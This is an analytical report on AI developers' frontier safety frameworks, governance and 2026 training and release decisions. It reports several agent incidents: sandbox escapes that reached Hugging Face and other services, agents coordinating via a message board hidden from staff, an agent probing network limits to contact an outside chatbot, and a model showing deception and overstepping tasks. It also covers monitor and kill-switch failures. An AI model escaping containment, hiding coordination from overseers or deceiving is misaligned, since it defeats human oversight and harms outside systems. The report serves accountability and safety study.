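OpenAI may also lower its requirements for a High or Critical ability if another developer releases a model with that ability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

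The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model protect the public less once an unprotected model with the same ability is available. Anthropic made a similar point when it defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could find the same flaws. But every developer can use this argument. Once one unsafe model is out, each further one adds little risk by comparison, so safeguards across the industry could fall to just above those of the least careful company. The requirement to announce any change is probably the best protection against this, because employees, customers and governments could then object.

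On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called on the leading developers to agree on shared thresholds and to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). One aim was to keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones. OpenAI proposed that developers start by showing that they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough.

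### OpenAI's rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, partly because of Astra and partly because one of its unreleased models had, during a test, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) argued for an approach that covered training as well as release.

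The 2025 framework already allowed OpenAI to assess a model during development, but focused on the period just before deployment. The Hugging Face break-in happened before that stage, when OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI having underestimated the model's abilities, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A framework that relies on predicting a model's abilities works poorly when the predictions are too low.

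OpenAI described several changes it had already made. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts OpenAI's staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. The rule is more concrete and demanding than most of the framework text it will join.

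OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its safety framework by early December. It promised to involve outside organisations in the revision, which may slow the work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 18, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains the model in isolated environments during research, tests its alignment and monitors it closely during internal deployment, and also guards against misuse after release. The post gives some idea of what a third version might contain, but it does not replace the thresholds of April 2025.

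In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. Readers therefore need both documents to see everything OpenAI has committed to.

It is also unclear who carries out the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

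### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic initially made a stronger promise than OpenAI did. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated this. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

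Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required filters against misuse and better protection of the model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined and planned to define them as models improved.

Anthropic revised the policy several times before the major change. Anthropic (2026) lists the revisions publicly, along with an October 2024 review of its compliance. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. Its new version of the policy lengthened the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

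In May 2025, the month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a hostile state. Anthropic described the change as minor, and such insiders are hard for any company to stop, but the change narrowed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

### Version 3 and the charge of a broken promise

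On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet that industry-wide standard alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect shows that the company's own plans for the threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons fall short of what it believes is safe. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that even a well-funded team could not use the model, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, apply them to more uses, and send policymakers ideas for detecting such threats.

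Two new documents go with the policy. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals. Anthropic grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as firm commitments. In February, for example, it gave itself until January 1, 2027 to become at least as good as all the outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programmes at finding ways around its chemical and biological filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded the goal as complete on October 6, after the company compared an automated system with programmes it ran from April to September.

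Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of rogue behaviour on numbered claims, such as that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, and includes a section on the argument's limits. Sceptics can challenge these claims one at a time, which would be harder if the report gave only a verdict that the models were safe. In some circumstances Anthropic must also have outside experts review the report.

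Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some safeguards might be more than any single company could achieve alone. RAND considers its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, impossible at present.

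Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought that would undermine the policy's purpose. It also argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, listed version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework among the company's failings because it abandons the commitment to slow down or stop on its own when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list along with a reply from Amodei, who pointed to decisions that had lost the company money or favour, including its delay of Mythos, its aggressive biology filters and the dispute with the Pentagon.

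The criticism is fair, judging by the text alone. A promise to stop matters most when competitors continue, because that is when stopping is hardest, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that situation. In its own review, Anthropic also credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters, which weakens its case. A binding rule had worked at least once, although Anthropic notes that it could meet the ASL-3 requirements by itself and might not be able to meet the ones that came next.

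Whether the world is less safe as a result depends on what a pause by one leading company would achieve. If rivals are only weeks behind, they would soon take its place, and Anthropic's argument is strong. If the pause persuaded governments or other developers to act, the old promise was worth keeping. Nobody has tried such a pause, so there is little evidence either way. Amodei's examples show that Anthropic sometimes makes large sacrifices, but its present leaders made those choices, and a different chief executive could choose otherwise without breaking the policy.

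Anthropic and OpenAI now respond to competitors' safety practices in opposite ways. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival is careless, while Anthropic starts with a more modest plan and has promised to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic has revised version 3 of its policy four times. In April it clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy does not require a pause. Later that month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May it changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026.

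Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and for automated research. It does not appear to have a separate threshold for cyberattack ability. Anthropic restricts that ability through the filters and vetted access described earlier, which it can loosen or tighten without changing the policy.

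### AI that speeds up AI research

Both companies worry about models that improve other models, because every other danger could then arrive faster than the companies can prepare for it. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

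Anthropic defines the second case as twice the normal rate of progress. If a developer triples its computing in a normal year and finds methods that get three times as much out of it, its effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year, as much as in two normal years. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the effort rarely brings twice the progress.

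The doubling must be relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the increase and that the trend would lead to still faster progress. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. It also cites criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, of a race towards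 AI that can build itself.

Acting on an expectation is cautious, because safeguards take time to build and a company that waits for proof may be too late. It also solves a problem Anthropic described in February, that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of this threshold. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The timing also invites some suspicion, because the announcement came nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors may like to hear that progress is about to double.

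Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a list of projects, such as ambitious research on security, central records of all critical AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour. It also commits the company to a Risk Report that at least one outside expert reviews, but doesn't oblige it to stop. Anthropic recommends that the industry do much more at this point, including adopting controls strong enough that even a malicious employee, or the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe.

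On November 30 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, whereas Anthropic's old policy might have required something like it.

OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for AI research higher. A model meets it if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold applies much earlier, at a doubling, but OpenAI's calls for a harsher response, halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

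### Google DeepMind

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and AI research. Google added manipulation in that version, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies had much the same evidence but disagreed about whether a model's ability to change people's beliefs could be catastrophic.

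A model reaches Google's cyber level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. Google runs early-warning tests with lower "alert thresholds". Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattack in 2025, although Google judged that it had not reached the level. The gap between the threshold and the level gives Google time to prepare, provided that the next model does not improve enough to reach the level.

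Before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level, it reviews a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. In 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced ability in AI research. It also recommends how securely to protect the weights at each critical level, partly as advice to the whole industry, since one company's security helps society less if other companies' weights are easy to steal. Google thus reached a position close to version 3 of Anthropic's framework before Anthropic did. It attracted less criticism, probably because it had never promised to stop development even if other companies continued.

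### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, lists catastrophic outcomes, and Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. One of the cyber outcomes is a fully automated break-in to a company network that follows best security practice. If a model would enable such an outcome and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly but not be enough to bring the outcome about, Meta does not release it until it has lowered the risk. A model that does no more than a competitor's existing one may not count as uniquely enabling an outcome. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for the five criteria it uses to choose which abilities to track.

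Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the same month. Microsoft tests for weapons-related help, cyberattack and advanced autonomy, starting with quick indicators and testing in more depth if those raise concern. It promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon has thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, and promised not to deploy a model that exceeded one unless appropriate safeguards were in place. Both companies also sell other developers' models through their clouds, and customers who use those models depend mainly on the original developer's framework.

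xAI's Risk Management Framework, of August 2025, is unusual in giving numbers. Among its conditions for release is that a model answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions, and that it lie in less than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models make statements they do not believe when under pressure. Numbers make it easy to see whether xAI has kept its word. But a model that lied 49% of the time on the test would pass, so a precise threshold is no protection if the company sets it too low.

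### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and grouped them under four headings: how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the process.

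The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Even a company that combined the best practices from all of them would have scored only 52%. Almost every company failed to state in numbers how much risk it would accept, set thresholds for pausing development, or search systematically for dangers it had not thought of.

The first gap helps explain why words like "many" and "acceptable" cause trouble. A nuclear regulator can compare the estimated yearly chance of a serious accident with a limit. An AI developer that promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk has no such limit, and its own staff decide when the risk is low enough. A developer could object that nobody can yet estimate the chance that a model helps cause a pandemic, and that an invented number would be worse than none. That is a reasonable defence for now, but without a number, nobody outside the company can show that it has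 broken its promise.

The study graded the companies' written frameworks, but a company with a thin framework may run careful tests, and one with an elaborate framework may ignore it. The percentages also depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them, and SaferAI advocates the kind of risk management that the study measured. The difference between scores of 33% and 35% therefore means little, but these limitations less easily explain why all the companies scored low.

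Later revisions have probably raised some scores and lowered others. Anthropic's Risk Reports and outside reviews would help it on governance and analysis, but its withdrawal of the unilateral promise to pause would count against it on one of the main gaps the study identified. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for stopping suspicious activity is the kind of specific trigger the study found lacking, but it applies to a single incident, not to a model's development as a whole. Neither company's framework states what probability of catastrophe the company would accept.

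## How decisions to train and release models are made

Safety frameworks leave companies to judge many questions, often with a launch date approaching, such as how many hardened systems a model must break into before it counts as Critical, or when its safeguards are good enough. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, released one it had rated Critical and held back that model's successor. Anthropic withheld a model from the public in April and postponed the training of another in November. The executives who made these choices also run the business, so it matters who advises them and can overrule them.

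### Who advises, decides and can overrule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend releasing a model, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other conditions for the launch. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI states in its 2025 framework that the group cannot "filibuster", so the company's leaders can decide without it. The leaders also appoint the group's members and chair and choose whom to reappoint when members' one-year terms end, so a member who opposes an important launch depends on the same leaders for another term.

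The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review these decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is the company's strongest formal check on release. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a launch in advance, so the committee can intervene before a release only if it learns of a problem in time. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework.

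At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the safety policy and interprets it where it is unclear, make the final decision on training and releasing models. Under version 3.4 of the policy, they approve each Risk Report along with the training and release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

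Anthropic needs explicit approval from its board and the Trust only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the risk. A veto is useful there because a company under competitive pressure can easily persuade itself that one more model makes little difference. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role", and in practice it will probably be the two people who would lose the final say if it does. OpenAI's clause on rivals requires a public announcement but not a board vote.

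Anthropic can also change the rules that create these checks. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, so the trustees cannot directly veto a change that reduces their own role. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed one internal check, citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. It had promised the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises it to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi counts the regular reports and the veto points among the few commitments that seem to matter, but concludes that the policy depends on trust in the company, which can rewrite it at any time.

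When a model comes out between two Risk Reports, the officer approves its release based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

Google divides the decision among committees. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework gave as examples the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. A model that had reached a critical level could be generally released only after such a committee found its safety case adequate. On paper, this gives the committees more power than OpenAI's advisory group, whose approval OpenAI's leaders don't need. But Google named the councils only as examples, so an outsider cannot tell which of them made a particular decision.

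### Why the danger can begin before release

The Hugging Face incident happened in July 2026 and involved no customers. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, in a sealed test environment with their usual safeguards switched off. The models used a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that paying close attention to agents' records is "101 of agent monitoring".

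OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The company had turned off this protection in its own laboratory because its framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses. This makes tests of dangerous abilities more realistic, but it also makes the model more dangerous and leaves only the sandbox to keep it out of other people's computers. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

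Internal deployment can carry similar risks for longer, because staff may use a new model for weeks before customers do. They may also give it access to the company's source code, its computing clusters and the systems that train the next model. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through the company's own. A review just before launch comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use.

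OpenAI's 2025 framework covered agents that the company used only internally, but only if they were substantially more capable than earlier systems. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not watched every training run or test in which a model used tools. It has since begun to require one safety review before employees use a model and another before customers do, and it now monitors all internal use that involves tools.

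Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, and its Risk Reports cover an unreleased model if it could add significantly to the risk of sabotage or of automated AI research. At a minimum, that includes any model the company uses for large-scale research without human involvement. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the added risk. A model could therefore do a month of research inside the company before outsiders learn that Anthropic considers it riskier than anything it has described. By contrast, a public release has a date and a system card, and customers can report problems.

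### Astra, from suspicion to release

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training. It held back its largest planned run for longer. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

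On the night of August 6, after several days of test results, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls. It also began to monitor everything Astra did with tools, including ordinary internal work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that the company had told the administration "voluntarily" about the delay, which suggests that OpenAI was not required to do so.

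Many Astra projects were still on hold on August 18. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after setting stricter requirements for the run's security and for evidence of the model's alignment, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating and published its case for release, and on September 3 it released the model.

OpenAI's case addressed the danger that criminals would use Astra and the danger that Astra would do harm on its own. OpenAI pointed to more reliable refusals, stronger filters and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities as protections against criminal use. It relied on better training, and on monitors that can stop a task, to prevent Astra from doing harm on its own. One of its tests began just after an automated reviewer had rejected an action the model proposed. Astra never tried to get around the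 reviewer, though it could have done so by exploiting a badly configured system. Its other options were to stop, look for a safer way, or try much the same thing again.

These results support the release, but they come from OpenAI's own tests, and a model that behaves well in a short trial may behave differently over days of work. The speed of the release is also a concern. In the 27 days between the first public warning and the release, OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required, built much of it, and judged that Astra met the standard. The company had a plausible reason to move quickly, since defenders could use Astra to find flaws before attackers did. But nobody could have tested the standard before OpenAI relied on it.

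OpenAI also said little about how it reached the decision. Its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 left out what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended and whether the board's committee had reviewed the release. Outsiders could read about Astra's behaviour in some detail but could not tell whether anyone at the company had argued against the launch.

### September's escape and the model OpenAI held back

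On September 20 an OpenAI agent got out of an environment that the company had cut off from the internet. The agent was searching for obscure information in an offline exercise, and when its searches failed, it began probing the network restrictions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and then sent it 18 requests for help with the task.

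OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic switch that should have ended the run failed, and staff shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts. Either staff took five times as long as the rule allows, or the monitoring system gave an escape to the internet too low a priority.

Before the run, OpenAI wrote a safety case assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the affected run, and it later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, or 11 days. The wider pause must have been slightly shorter, since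 it began after the affected run had stopped.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. After July it had removed many internet connections but left some for purposes such as logging and signing in. The agents found flaws in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The repairs after the Hugging Face break-in had therefore left weaknesses that OpenAI could have found earlier by attacking its own systems more thoroughly.

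OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using a stored copy of parts of the web. The safety case that determines whether a training run can go ahead now also includes attacks by the company's own agents. This improves how OpenAI decides, because it now has to try to disprove assumptions such as "the model cannot reach the internet". The need for this was greater than the two best-known incidents suggest. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

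In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the first Astra as its most aligned model to date. OpenAI evidently cannot rely on one model's test results to show that the next will behave well.

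This is the best evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a finished product. Commercial incentives conflicted with safety less than they might seem to here, because businesses would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions either. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that failed only on a danger they would never see. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the product line was delayed by about a month.

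### Anthropic's delays and Google's staged release

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws, and gave access to selected organisations. In June it offered the public a model from the next generation, Fable 5, with strong filters. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattack, so its leaders apparently used their judgement in deciding to withhold Mythos. The decision reflects well on them, but different leaders could have released the model without breaking the policy.

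Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up with development. Amodei announced the pause in an essay on November 30. He also delayed initial training of the next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted this. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

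The 14-day wait may be the most interesting of these measures because it applies inside the company, where a new model can speed up work on its successor. Two weeks would give staff time to examine the model before that work begins, but that is short compared with the months that OpenAI's agents cooperated unnoticed.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. That is plausible, because Anthropic's other research continues, its computers can do other work, and rivals don't stop. By that estimate, the delay does very little to slow the whole field. But Amodei said its purpose was to allow time for security and alignment work, and six weeks of that work could achieve much more than the forecast suggests, depending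 on what Anthropic changes before January.

The pause in general release may also do Anthropic little harm at first. It released Fable 5 in June, 5.1 around the start of September and 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the announcement. At that rate, customers would not have expected another top model until the second half of January. The pause will start to harm Anthropic only if the filters take longer than that to improve.

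Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in stages, starting with selected users in October 2026. A staged release lets a company watch how a small group uses a model and fix problems before millions of people have it. It also lets the company spread out demand for scarce computing, so staging alone doesn't show that safety was the reason. Staging doesn't reduce the risks from testing and internal use, which come before release.

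### What the decisions had in common

The companies' written policies explain few of the choices they made in 2026.

| Decision | Did written policy require it? | What outsiders could examine at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, April | Apparently not, as the policy has no separate cyber threshold | Anthropic's description of the model's abilities |
| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, July to August | No, the framework ties halts to capability thresholds | An outline, with a full technical report still to come on August 18 |
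| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, August 7 | Yes, and on a strict reading it required a complete halt | The conclusion, without test scores |
| OpenAI releases Astra, September 3 | It allowed release once leaders judged the safeguards sufficient | Test summaries from September 1, and the system card on the day |
| OpenAI stops frontier training, September 20 | Not by a threshold, but the safety case for the run had failed | An account of what the agent did |
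| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Probably, if the model was as capable as Astra | The general reason |
| Anthropic delays training and general release, November 30 | No | Amodei's essay |

Only the August halt clearly followed from a threshold that a company had written down in advance, and OpenAI applied that threshold loosely. In most of the other cases, executives used their discretion to be more careful than the written rules required, and they could have used it to proceed instead.

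OpenAI slowed Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before either model had, as far as is known, harmed anyone outside the company. But the two general stops in training came only after agents had reached the internet. OpenAI's process therefore worked better for the abilities and behaviour of a finished model, which it had planned to measure, than for the security of its own research environment, which it had assumed was adequate.

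OpenAI's board could have reversed the Astra release, and Anthropic's could have objected to any plan that Amodei approved. Neither company has described a case this year in which directors overruled executives on safety. That could mean that the executives decided well or that the directors did not look hard enough. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with commentary from the company's trustees, but a short published account of what the board asked before each major release, and what answers it got, would show much more.

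On September 29 the main developers signed a one-page White House accord that includes independent board oversight among its "four layers of controls and auditing". OpenAI and Anthropic already have independent oversight bodies, so this part of the accord formally changes little for them. The accord would matter more if it led the companies to show that the oversight changes decisions.

### Commercial pressure and the warnings at OpenAI

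On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The report fits OpenAI's own disclosures that its monitoring did not cover all the work in which models used tools and that the agents' message board went unnoticed for months. However, a large company gets many warnings, and it is easy to pick out the correct ones afterwards. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise a concern, but the Times's account suggests that the weak point was how executives responded.

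If the account is right, OpenAI's later caution is weaker evidence of good governance, since it followed a public embarrassment that the company might have avoided. Still, OpenAI stopped parts of its most advanced training for about 25 days in total between July and October, and it now spends extra computing on monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a tiny fraction of the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September, so the lost training time and the delayed product were probably larger sacrifices.

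Some of the delays may also have been smaller sacrifices than they appear. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra strained OpenAI's computing capacity so badly that the company stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that short of capacity gives up less by halting a training run, because it may be able to use some of the machines to serve customers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI stopped training on September 20 for this reason, since it had just seen an agent escape. Still, the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much a company gave up for safety.

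Pressure from staff pushes developers toward caution. Siddiqui links OpenAI's more cautious tone in September to resignations, warnings from former researchers, and the disclosures about agents that broke out of sandboxes. At a company meeting that month, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with OpenAI's rivals. That would remove the strongest commercial objection to stopping, that competitors would catch up or pull ahead, but the companies would have to agree on when the pause starts, what it covers and how to verify compliance.

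Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay is sensible because public shareholders would add to the pressure for growth. But investors who buy privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion will expect growth too.

Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. It released Fable 5.2 on November 9, began presenting its shares to investors the next day, and announced its delays on November 30, 11 days after trading began. A sceptic would say that it launched the product, raised the money and only then slowed down. Amodei may also have felt freer to disappoint investors once the sale was over, or the company may not have finished planning the measures. The dates don't settle which explanation is right, but the company announced no pause while it was selling shares.

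Anthropic's policy offers little protection if commercial pressure grows. It commits the company to delaying in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that meets its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must match their protection before it goes ahead. Neither situation covers a close race against a less careful rival, when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. In that case, the policy says only that the company would "strongly consider" a pause.

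## How outsiders check the developers

Most of the evidence behind the companies' decisions in 2026 came from their own tests. Outsiders, mainly non-profit research groups and government institutes, check some of it. How much they can find out depends on what the developer lets them see.

### What an assessor can see

Anyone with an account can test a released model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't edit the result. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office did this covertly in the spring and got past the safeguards of four companies' models. But these tests happen only after release, and testers see only answers that have passed through the filters, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped without them.

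Developers also give outside testers access to unreleased models. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it had outside groups look at deception, hacking, planning laboratory work and doing long tasks without supervision. Testers get from less than a week to more than 20 working days with a model.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued against relying on tests of nearly finished models. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every system where agents work.

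An outsider needs internal data to assess those procedures. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine whether agents inside the companies could start running without permission. METR saw unreleased models and their raw reasoning. The companies approved what METR disclosed, but METR reported that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

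Embedded assessors go further and work on the developer's premises, where they can question staff and follow up what they hear. After the Hugging Face break-in, in which several agents had worked together, OpenAI let in two METR researchers and one from another non-profit to investigate. According to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three had two days on site at first and six in the end, or at most 18 working days between them. They had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

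### METR's assessment of Anthropic

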